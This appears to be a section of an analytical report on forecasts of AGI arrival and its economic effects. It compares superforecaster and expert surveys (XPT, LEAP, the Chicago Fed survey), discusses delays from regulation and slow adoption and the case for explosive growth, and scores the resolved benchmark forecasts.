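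Forecasters who appeal to reversion to the mean must first choose which historical record to take the mean from. Some members of team 337 looked at 78 years of improvement in data processing and argued that even a fraction of that rate would bring far more computing power within a couple of decades. This is as much an outside view as an argument from 75 years of disappointment with AI, and the two records cover nearly the same years. The computing record is a better guide to whether inputs to AI will keep growing, while the AI record is more relevant to whether those inputs will be enough for AGI.

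By 2022 forecasters could also observe AI's outputs directly, including the jump in MATH scores. The jump was evidence of the kind the prior excludes, though it did not prove that AGI was near. The prior also excludes evidence that AGI is far off. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% when he adds that AGI will not arrive by 2025, which has since proved correct. A forecaster can cite what AI still cannot do to justify a near-term probability below the base rate, as the superforecasters' 1% by 2030 seems to require, but must then also count AI's recent gains in ability.

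## Expected delays from deployment, regulation, war and other shocks

A compute-requirement model estimates when somebody can probably afford to train a transformative system. Its fourth premise is that the system and its effects will follow without much delay. The XPT contains two kinds of evidence against this premise. Several teams wrote in their rationales that events such as war and regulation could stop people from building advanced AI. The superforecasters' growth forecasts also imply that AI would change the economy slowly, or never very much, even after somebody had built it.

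Cotra expected her model to be too early in the short term, because regulation, missing data sets and robustness testing could delay developers, and too late in the long run. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she could not tell which error would be larger between 10 and 50 years ahead, so she used the model's output unchanged. She therefore assumed that delays and short cuts roughly cancel from 2030 to 2070, and a sceptic has to argue that the delays are larger.

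### Delays in the written rationales

Hadshar lists war, deliberate slowdowns, catastrophes, economic downturns and attacks on AI systems as outside causes that teams gave for later dates, but does not list slow adoption. Hadshar's quotations come from questions about AI catastrophe, the date of advanced AI, training runs and Nick Bostrom's judgement, so the list would miss any adoption arguments that teams made when they forecast growth or employment. Williams, who summarised the XPT's cross-cutting questions with FRI, reports that teams disagreed about whether GDP and living standards would rise at all, and about how likely AI was to enable progress. She mentions no argument about how quickly companies would adopt AI. There is little written evidence that superforecasters expected slow adoption, and most of the case for it has to come from their numerical forecasts.

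Team 336 raised "possible legislation or pushback against AI" if people came to see it as a threat to humanity, and team 344 considered that people might deliberately slow progress. Team 336 raised this under a question about the size of the largest training run. If its members lowered their spending forecasts for this reason, the dates that Cotra's model gives with the superforecasters' inputs already include some of the delay.

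Team 336's argument also depends on AI advancing fast enough to frighten people. Such regulation would delay TAI most in scenarios where it would otherwise come early. It is therefore a better reason to assign TAI a low probability in the 2030s than by 2070, unless governments kept the restrictions for decades and enforced them everywhere that someone could afford a large training run.

Team 339 wrote that wars might halt progress but could also speed it up through an arms race. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips, but would also give governments a strong reason to fund AI and new chip factories.

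The evidence on recession is weaker than FRI's heading suggests. FRI cites only one rationale there, in which team 343 mentioned existential risks, slow scientific progress and unknown theoretical obstacles, but not a recession. Team 336 gave a clearer example when it mentioned the end of easy money under the question on training costs. In any case, a recession of ordinary length would delay AGI by a few years at most.

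Team 341 gave the most detailed argument of this group. It thought attacks would slow the development of AGI and perhaps reverse it at times. The attackers might include states, protesters, criminals, cryptocurrency miners who wanted the computing power, and even other AGI systems. They could poison the training data, sabotage a data centre, or exploit the slow reactions of a system spread over many sites. The team cited the history of attacks on computer systems, but computers spread through the whole economy over the same period, even though attacks made them more expensive to run. The team also wrote the passage under questions about AI catastrophe, so it may have been explaining why AI would do little harm.

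### How much catastrophes can explain

Some participants thought humanity might not survive long enough to build advanced AI. Team 338 based its highest forecasts on this risk. It put the chance of human extinction by distant dates above 5%, so its 95th-percentile answer was that nobody would ever build advanced AI. Team 343 added that AGI might change the world so radically that nobody could run the tests, in which case AI's arrival would itself cause the late date.

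The risk of human extinction before advanced AI can explain little of the superforecasters' later AI dates. According to Williams, their median 5th-percentile date for extinction was 2250, long after their 95th-percentile date for advanced AI, 2120. The experts gave earlier dates for AI even though their 5th-percentile date for extinction was 2080, which gave them more reason than the superforecasters to expect extinction to delay it.

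A lesser catastrophe could also set technology back. Participants forecast the chance that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years, most probably because of nuclear war. Superforecasters and experts both put it at about 2% to 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, which suggests about 4% by 2070. If every such disaster prevented AGI, Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs would give about a 34% chance of AGI by 2070 instead of 35%, still far above the 13% that superforecasters gave in the survey.

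A member of team 344 argued that a catastrophe not caused by AI was the most likely reason Bostrom would not affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. That argument accompanied a forecast of 100% for 2050, which allows no chance of such a catastrophe.

### What the growth forecasts imply

In the postmortem survey, the same 78 superforecasters forecast both AGI and explosive growth, defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. A rebound after a war or pandemic does not count until output has passed its old peak. Dividing the growth forecast by the AGI forecast gives a rough probability that AGI, if it arrives by 2070, brings explosive growth by then.

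| Forecast for 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| A year of growth above 15% | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth forecast divided by AGI forecast | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The experts mostly expected AGI to bring explosive growth, while the superforecasters mostly did not. The superforecasters doubted this link slightly more than they doubted that affordable compute would lead to AGI, where the corresponding ratio with Cotra's model was 0.37.

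AGI might arrive in 2065 but transform the economy only after 2070, so some of the 0.29 could reflect a delay. The forecasts for 2100 can test this. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 3.75% probability of affordable compute by about 2031. If explosive growth always followed 39 years later, its probability by 2070 would match the superforecasters' answer. Its probability by 2100 would be about 28%, the model's figure for affordable compute by 2061, but the superforecasters gave 3%.

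A fixed delay, even of four decades, therefore can't explain the superforecasters' answers. Most of them must have thought world economic growth would stay below 15% a year however long people had to adopt the technology. They could still have expected AI to transform the economy over several decades.

They may also not have connected the two questions. World output has never grown by 15% in a year, and a forecaster who looks at that record could answer 3% without thinking much about AGI. The ratio of 0.29 also divides one group median by another, so it may not describe any individual forecaster. But the experts answered under the same conditions, and their ratio was more than twice as high.

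### How powerful AI could change the economy slowly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, surveyed economists and others about growth under different rates of AI progress. Economists who expected modest growth despite transformative technology most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise measured productivity. Companies had to replace equipment, retrain people and reorganise their work before they gained much.

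Slow adoption both delays and lowers the peak growth rate. Suppose AI eventually makes the world ten times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If that gain is spread evenly over 30 years on top of ordinary growth of 3%, output grows by about 11% a year, which is below the survey's 15% threshold. Growth reaches 15% only if the gain arrives within about 21 years.

Tasks that AI cannot do could also limit the total gain. Economists call a version of this the Baumol effect. When some activities become much more productive, those that don't improve take up a growing share of spending. In the extreme case where every product needs fixed amounts of each kind of work, if AI does 80% of the work at no cost and all the workers move to the remaining 20%, output can rise at most fivefold. The maximum multiple is one divided by the share of work that AI can't do.

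The table combines this limit with the speed of adoption, assuming an even spread and 3% ordinary growth.

| Share of work AI cannot do | Largest possible gain in output | Longest adoption period that still gives 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6 years |
| 20% | 5-fold | 15 years |
| 10% | 10-fold | 21 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 42 years |

Real economies are more flexible than this, because people can buy less of whatever stays expensive. Adoption is also usually fastest midway through, so annual growth could exceed 15% for a few years even if the average did not. Still, the numbers show how someone can expect AI to do half or even 80% of all work and reasonably give explosive growth a low probability.

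The argument applies much better to the XPT's advanced AI than to AGI in the postmortem survey, because the survey defined AGI as AI that fully substitutes for human labour, which would leave no work that only people can do. A superforecaster who accepted that definition and still gave explosive growth about a 29% chance needed other reasons, such as slow adoption, laws that reserve some jobs for people, or physical limits.

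Economists in the Chicago Fed survey named physical limits, including shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres. One wrote of the period to 2030 that "power plants and robots need to be built first". Others mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration, which would slow growth with or without AI. Some added that, in the fastest scenario, output could fall if large numbers of people left work, or if there was unrest or a catastrophe caused by AI.

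These causes differ in what they delay and in how a compute-requirement model treats them.

| Cause | What it delays | Treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on training, or a deliberate slowdown | Building | Left out |
| War that cuts the chip supply | Building and use | Could enter as dearer computation, but the trends are smooth |
| Recession | Building and use | Could enter as lower spending, but the trends are smooth |
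| Attacks and sabotage | Building and use | Left out |
| Global catastrophe | Building and use | Left out |
| Laws on where AI may be used | Use | Left out |
| Slow reorganisation by companies | Use | Left out |
| Work that AI cannot do | Size of the effect | Included if the compute requirement is for a system that can do it |
| Shortage of power, chips or robots | Building and use | Included only through the price of a training run |

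P(t) is defined as only the probability that somebody can pay for training, so it excludes most causes that delay the use of AI. Some of these causes could also affect the building of AI. AI companies pay for new training runs partly with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue, so slow adoption by customers also slows the growth in spending.

### The case for explosive growth

In Open Philanthropy's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson examined whether ordinary economic forecasting could rule out Cotra's dates. Cotra's TAI would raise growth roughly tenfold, so strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% until 2100 would rule out its arrival this century. Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss that possibility, and that on one plausible view sufficiently advanced AI should be expected to cause explosive growth.

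A simple model shows why. Let s be the share of output that people invest, v the value of the machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, and δ the share of machines that wear out each year. If there are always enough workers to run the machines,

growth = s/v − δ

A shortage of workers normally limits economic growth. When an economy keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce, each new machine adds less output than the last, so long-run growth depends on new ideas. AI that fully substitutes for labour would remove this limit, because factories could produce substitutes for workers as well as other machines.

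This alone would not necessarily cause explosive growth. If people invest 25% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and v is 3, growth is about 3.3%. For growth to reach 15% at the same investment rate, v must fall to 1.25. The machines, including the computers and robots that replace people, would then have to produce output worth their own cost in 15 months. A higher investment rate would help, but much depends on how cheaply AI and robots can do the work.

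AI that does research could lower that cost. Its discoveries make machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more such AI, which makes further discoveries. Karger and colleagues report that, in theoretical models reviewed by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, growth can keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research. Epoch's GATE model and Davidson's successor to Cotra's model include a similar feedback loop, in which effective compute lets AI take over more tasks and some of the gains pay for further progress.

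*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles estimates of AI's effect on annual growth that range from 0.15 to 30 percentage points. The highest comes from a 2025 Epoch model, while a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate is 1.5 points. The low estimates often concern more limited AI. Daron Acemoglu's figure of about 0.07 points a year for productivity, which Karger and colleagues cite, assumes what he considers realistic near-term adoption of AI that helps with a limited set of tasks. It is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could replace all labour.

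Defenders of explosive growth can also answer the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to redesign the building to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that can do everything a remote employee does could take over an existing job with little reorganisation. It could also do much of the reorganising. Past adoption was slow partly because skilled people were scarce, and with such an AI, skilled labour would no longer be scarce.

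Laws and physical limits are harder to overcome this way. An AI can design a power station quickly, but people or robots still have to build it, and a more capable AI still needs permission to practise medicine. Competition between countries would weaken legal limits, though perhaps not enough to reach the survey's threshold of 15% world growth in a year. If a country with a quarter of world output adopted AI freely and the rest kept growing at 3%, that country would have to grow by 51% in a year to meet the threshold.

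Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two supporters of the explosive view whom Karger and colleagues cite, give such obstacles considerable weight. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, assuming that someone develops AI able to substitute broadly for human labour. The superforecasters' implied 29% by 2070 is lower, but not far lower. On these figures, much of the gap between a 3% or 4% probability of explosive growth and one of several tens of per cent comes from the estimated chance of AGI itself.

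### The METR and FRI pilot survey

Two later surveys separated beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its effects. In 2025, METR and FRI surveyed eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, and first asked them how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

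The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR and FRI asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. The superforecasters evidently accepted that such an AI could speed up research, and mainly doubted that it would exist in time.

The survey also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, and the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI, which they expected to change energy use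 massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI and expected technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

This is more direct evidence than anything in the XPT summaries that superforecasters expect friction after AI becomes capable. But it comes from ten people, and METR warns that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Doubling energy use in a year is also a much stricter test than 15% economic growth, because the world would have to double its fuel supply and build many power stations. A forecaster could therefore think 15% growth fairly likely even if they thought doubling energy use was almost impossible.

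### The Chicago Fed survey

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on it. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy in each case.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform all freelance software engineers, and control robots that help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The forecasts for this scenario nearly isolate the fourth premise, because participants had to assume that the system already existed.

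The superforecasters gave this scenario an average probability of 12.6%. The table shows median forecasts for the middle of the century.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth, 2045–2049, whatever happens with AI | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual US growth, 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050, rapid scenario | 54.6% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
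| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050, rapid scenario | 33% | 62% | 60% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2050, rapid scenario | 19.5% | 15% | 19.5% |

The median superforecaster expects that, fifteen to twenty years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, the economy will be growing at about the rate of the postwar boom and more than half of adults will still be in the labour force. The typical growth forecast runs from 1% at the 10th percentile to 7% at the 90th. A quarter of the superforecasters took very fast growth seriously, giving at least a 10% chance that growth would average about 12% or more.

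The most striking difference is in adoption. In the rapid scenario, superforecasters expect generative AI to assist with a third of work hours in 2050, about half the share that economists and AI experts expect. Their labour force forecast is almost the same as the economists', so a belief that AI will replace workers instead of assisting them probably does not explain the gap. Their forecast for AI's electricity use is also at least as high as the other groups'. They seem to doubt that people will use AI throughout their work, though the published results do not explain the low figure.

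Karger and colleagues found that the main reason superforecasters wrote down for their growth forecasts was the historical growth trend, which was not a leading reason for any other group. Economists talked more about adoption. This supports the suspicion that the low probabilities for explosive growth in the XPT came largely from a base rate. If so, superforecasters did not need a theory of why AI would spread slowly, and it is less surprising that FRI's summaries don't include one.

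The survey may also have encouraged caution. Its instructions reminded participants that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay real use, and its interface prominently displayed historical data. The authors acknowledge that participants may have anchored on those data. The forecasts are also five-year averages for one country, so they can't be compared directly with a single year of 15% growth worldwide. Even so, a median of 4% is far below 15%, and no group forecast anything like the 30% growth that Davidson and Cotra discuss.

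### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The Chicago Fed survey reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance in the combined forecasts. In economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. For superforecasters, these figures were 0.5% and 10.8%. Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts (79%) came from each person's own uncertainty within a scenario.

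This result partly follows from the modest growth forecasts. The middle half of superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 5% and 15%. If rapid progress raises growth in the 2040s by about 1.5 percentage points, moving from 5% to 15% changes a person's overall forecast by only 0.15 points. The same difference in probability would matter much more to someone who expects AI to raise growth to 30%. Few people in the sample held such views, and Karger and colleagues accept that their rapid scenario may be milder than what the most confident people in the industry expect.

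The paper also notes that two people can accept the same scenario but imagine different AI abilities, especially in robotics, so some disagreement that looks economic may be about AI. The decomposition is therefore good evidence about why mainstream forecasters disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the people who build explosive-growth models.

FRI's monthly expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The panel's 55 superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and the slow scenario 26%, compared with 40.5%. Their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was still 2.5%. The samples differ, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind about AI, but it shows that a group of forecasters can be more optimistic about AI's abilities without forecasting higher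 growth.

### Adoption and growth so far

Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35% of US work hours in 2024, according to baseline figures Karger and colleagues gave participants. US economic growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain, was about 1% a year. None of these figures shows an acceleration like the one Cotra associates with transformative AI.

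They are weak evidence for slow adoption in the long run, because under almost any theory AI would have had little effect on total output at this stage. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in every hour of AI-assisted work, output in 2024 would have been only about 3% higher, less than a year and a half of ordinary growth. Economists expect the share of work hours assisted by AI to triple to about 10% by 2030, or to reach 24% if AI progress is rapid.

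Studies of employment disagree. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar falls in Denmark, but the falls were not strongly linked to whether a company had adopted generative AI. One would expect such a link if AI were replacing young workers, so something else may have reduced hiring.

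AI has had a much larger effect on investment than on productivity. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had capital expenditures of about $448 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. Building data centres adds to GDP straight away, whether or not customers later find the services useful. Faster GDP growth during the construction boom would therefore not prove that AI had overcome the obstacles to adoption. Better evidence would be faster growth in output per hour across industries that use AI but do not build it.

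## How the forecasts have fared and how superforecasters' dates have moved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and none was about when AGI would arrive. The superforecasters had considered all four test results unlikely.

### The resolved questions about AI

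Three of the four questions were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, which presumably means a result at least that good.

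| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, but they gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, because one improvement in language models raises the scores on all four tests. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts' view by about 3 to 1.

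The experts' figures probably come from very few people. FRI reports that domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2030. That was the median forecast of the five AI experts who answered, so "domain experts" here seems to mean only AI experts.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake shortly before, when they badly underestimated MATH scores in the Hypermind contest. That contest ended in the month the XPT began, so XPT participants had a chance to allow for that error.

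### Climate technology and overall accuracy

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

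Superforecasters expected less technological change than the specialists did in both climate technology and AI. Their forecasts were more accurate than the specialists' on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. Team 341 had remarked that experts tend to be optimistic about their own fields, which was true of the climate experts but not of the AI experts.

Across all 38 questions, the groups of XPT participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

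Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done terribly on AI benchmarks, so its good overall score does not justify expecting little progress in AI.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer the group's date of 2060 to any one superforecaster's. But a median cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person, and most participants made the same mistake about language models.

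### How surprising the Olympiad gold was

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad result revealed little about AI's progress. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of those five between 5 and 25 points and the sixth at 50. By his ratings, only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems at 25 or below.

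AI could already solve problems of that difficulty. Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think model had solved a 30-point problem from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved a 40-point problem in 2024. Epoch thinks the advance was in reliability, because the models had only one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. No program can check proofs written in ordinary language, so the result has some bearing on other work that is hard to verify.

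This is a good argument about what someone who followed AI closely in June 2025 should have learned a month later, but it does little to defend the forecasters who gave the result a 2.3% chance in 2022. The unusually easy set of problems may have brought the medal forward by a year or so. But if AI already had most of the necessary ability before the contest, progress had exceeded the superforecasters' expectations even earlier than the medal's date suggests.

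### What the misses imply for AGI dates

FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. This finding doesn't directly show whether accuracy was related to AGI dates, because two people can expect AGI in the same year and disagree about whether it will be dangerous. The accuracy score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

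Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant.

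These forecasters mostly did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated the leading score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points and overestimated the one on a software benchmark by seven. However, they were forecasting only one year ahead, compared with two or three years for the XPT's participants.

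People can also agree about benchmarks and still give AGI dates decades apart. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances quickly, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how well a high benchmark score reflects the ability to do real work. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, whereas AI research involves huge bodies of code and many jobs at once.

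The results so far therefore don't count against superforecasters who gave late dates because they thought benchmarks mean little. But the XPT's superforecasters also expected benchmark scores to rise slowly, and their late dates have lost support to the extent that they relied on that expectation. These four questions didn't test their doubts about whether AI could do whole jobs or how fast it would change the economy.

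### The four-part test and the questions open until 2030

No developer appears to have shown that a single system meets all four of the XPT's criteria for advanced AI. FRI lists the date of advanced AI among the questions it will revisit in 2030.

Models that have proved open conjectures can presumably handle the question-answering and interview-level coding parts. The remaining parts are the Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge. Developers gain little by attempting either, as team 336 foresaw for the game, so the lack of an announced pass is weak evidence that AI still falls short. If an AI passes the full test before 2030, that will be at least five years before the superforecasters' 90% interval begins in 2035.

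The AI experts gave a 9% probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the AI experts' forecast by nine to one. If he does not, it will barely favor the superforecasters' forecast, because both groups considered that outcome very likely.

Other questions due in 2030 cover US spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. The last two are relevant to the belief that AI will change the economy slowly.

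### What the sceptics expected in 2023

In April and May 2023 FRI tried to find out why people who had studied the same arguments still disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read and debated with 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

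The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics' median probability that it would arrive by 2100 was 90%, and the worried experts' was 88%. The project defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

A few months earlier, 78 superforecasters had given AGI a 13% chance by 2070. A group holding both views about the same kind of AI would have to place 77 percentage points of probability between 2070 and 2100. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The earlier survey required AI to substitute fully for human labour, while the 2023 question covered only cognitive work. Nine superforecasters chosen for their low estimates of AI risk are also a poor sample of the original group, though that selection should favour later dates.

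The two groups disagreed more about what would follow. The worried experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people after AI could do most cognitive work. They also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. These arguments are clearer written evidence of an expected delay between ability and impact than anything in the XPT rationales that Hadshar quotes.

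The wording of the question partly explains the 405-year gap. A reader commenting on the project's announcement asked whether "displaced" would include people choosing to follow good advice from AI, or gradually merging with it. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the wording was highly imperfect and said it wished it had asked directly about superintelligent abilities.

### Why they still disagreed about risk

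By the end of the project, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried experts put it at 20%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a near-permanent collapse. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to timing, because the sceptics thought it would take a long time for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

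The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics spread this probability over the whole period, while the worried experts put most of it before 2100.

Faster progress on benchmarks would not have persuaded either side. The project looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together, and questions about progress in many AI abilities did not rank highly. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Each group also thought it would learn a good deal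 from whether its own peers changed their minds, which lends some support to the suspicion that the XPT's superforecasters converged partly because they trusted one another.

The sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps help predict the future. A commenter suggested that this came from the positions rather than from temperament, because someone predicting a break with history has to build an argument, while someone predicting continuity can point to the record. Readers also disagreed about what the lack of persuasion showed. One participant pointed out that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they already disagreed. Another replied that the less selectively chosen group in the XPT had not been persuaded either.

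### The dates superforecasters gave in 2026

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey that supplied the February 2026 growth forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for AGI dates. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year for that agreement is 2047. The experts also gave 80%, with a median year of 2050.

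| Forecast | When made | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI, four-part test | June–October 2022 | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | June–October 2022 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070, full substitution for labour | November 2022–February 2023 | 13% | 25% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, cognitive work only | April–May 2023 | 90% (sceptics) | 88% (worried experts) |
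| Panel majority agrees AGI exists before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of that agreement, if it happens | April–May 2026 | 2047 | 2050 |

The superforecasters' 2047 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so they gave AGI only about a 40% chance by 2047. The 13-year difference between 2060 and 2047 is therefore not a valid measure of how far their date has moved.

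The experts' answers allow a rough estimate of a date that accounts for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree. If the panel does agree, the experts see a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, and a straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2057. If the superforecasters' answers spread out in the same way, their comparable date is about 2054. Multiplying two medians may not give any one person's view, but 2054 is a fairer comparison with 2060 than 2047 is.

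The definitions also differ. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes a stricter standard, which requires AI to beat the top human performance. LEAP's definition is far more demanding than the XPT's, which requires a long conversation, some coding problems and an Atari game. A superforecaster who gives 2054 for LEAP's AGI should give an earlier date for the XPT's advanced AI, so superforecasters' dates for the XPT's milestone have probably moved more than six years earlier since 2022. Nobody has asked the XPT question again, so the size of the shift is unknown.

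The 13% from the postmortem survey is a poor comparison because, under that survey's definition, AGI also had to do physical work, and do it cheaply. A system that costs five times as much as an employee could meet LEAP's definition without replacing many people. The high figure for 2100 is not new, since the 2023 sceptics had already put the probability of powerful cognitive AI by then at 90%, before most of the recent progress.

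The order of the two groups has changed more clearly. In 2022 the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 it was three years earlier. On METR's measure of task length, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Some of the reversal may reflect a different choice of experts, because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the XPT's were an unusual group with many ties to effective altruism.

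### Changes among the same people

LEAP has directly measured changes in opinion on one question. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked participants how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap between the groups in nine months.

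In 2025 superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as AI's most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The superforecasters still gave only an 8.5% chance to level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans.

The scale measures impact, so this movement is relevant to the superforecasters' doubt that capable AI would change the world quickly. But in February 2026, the same panel's superforecasters still gave a median forecast of 2.5% economic growth for the late 2040s. Expecting AI to matter as much as electricity is consistent with expecting ordinary growth, because electricity transformed society without ever making the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

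### How the reasons compare with those of 2022

FRI also asked LEAP participants what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results gives the dates without these factors. The best evidence of how the reasons have changed therefore comes from the 2023 project and the wave that followed.

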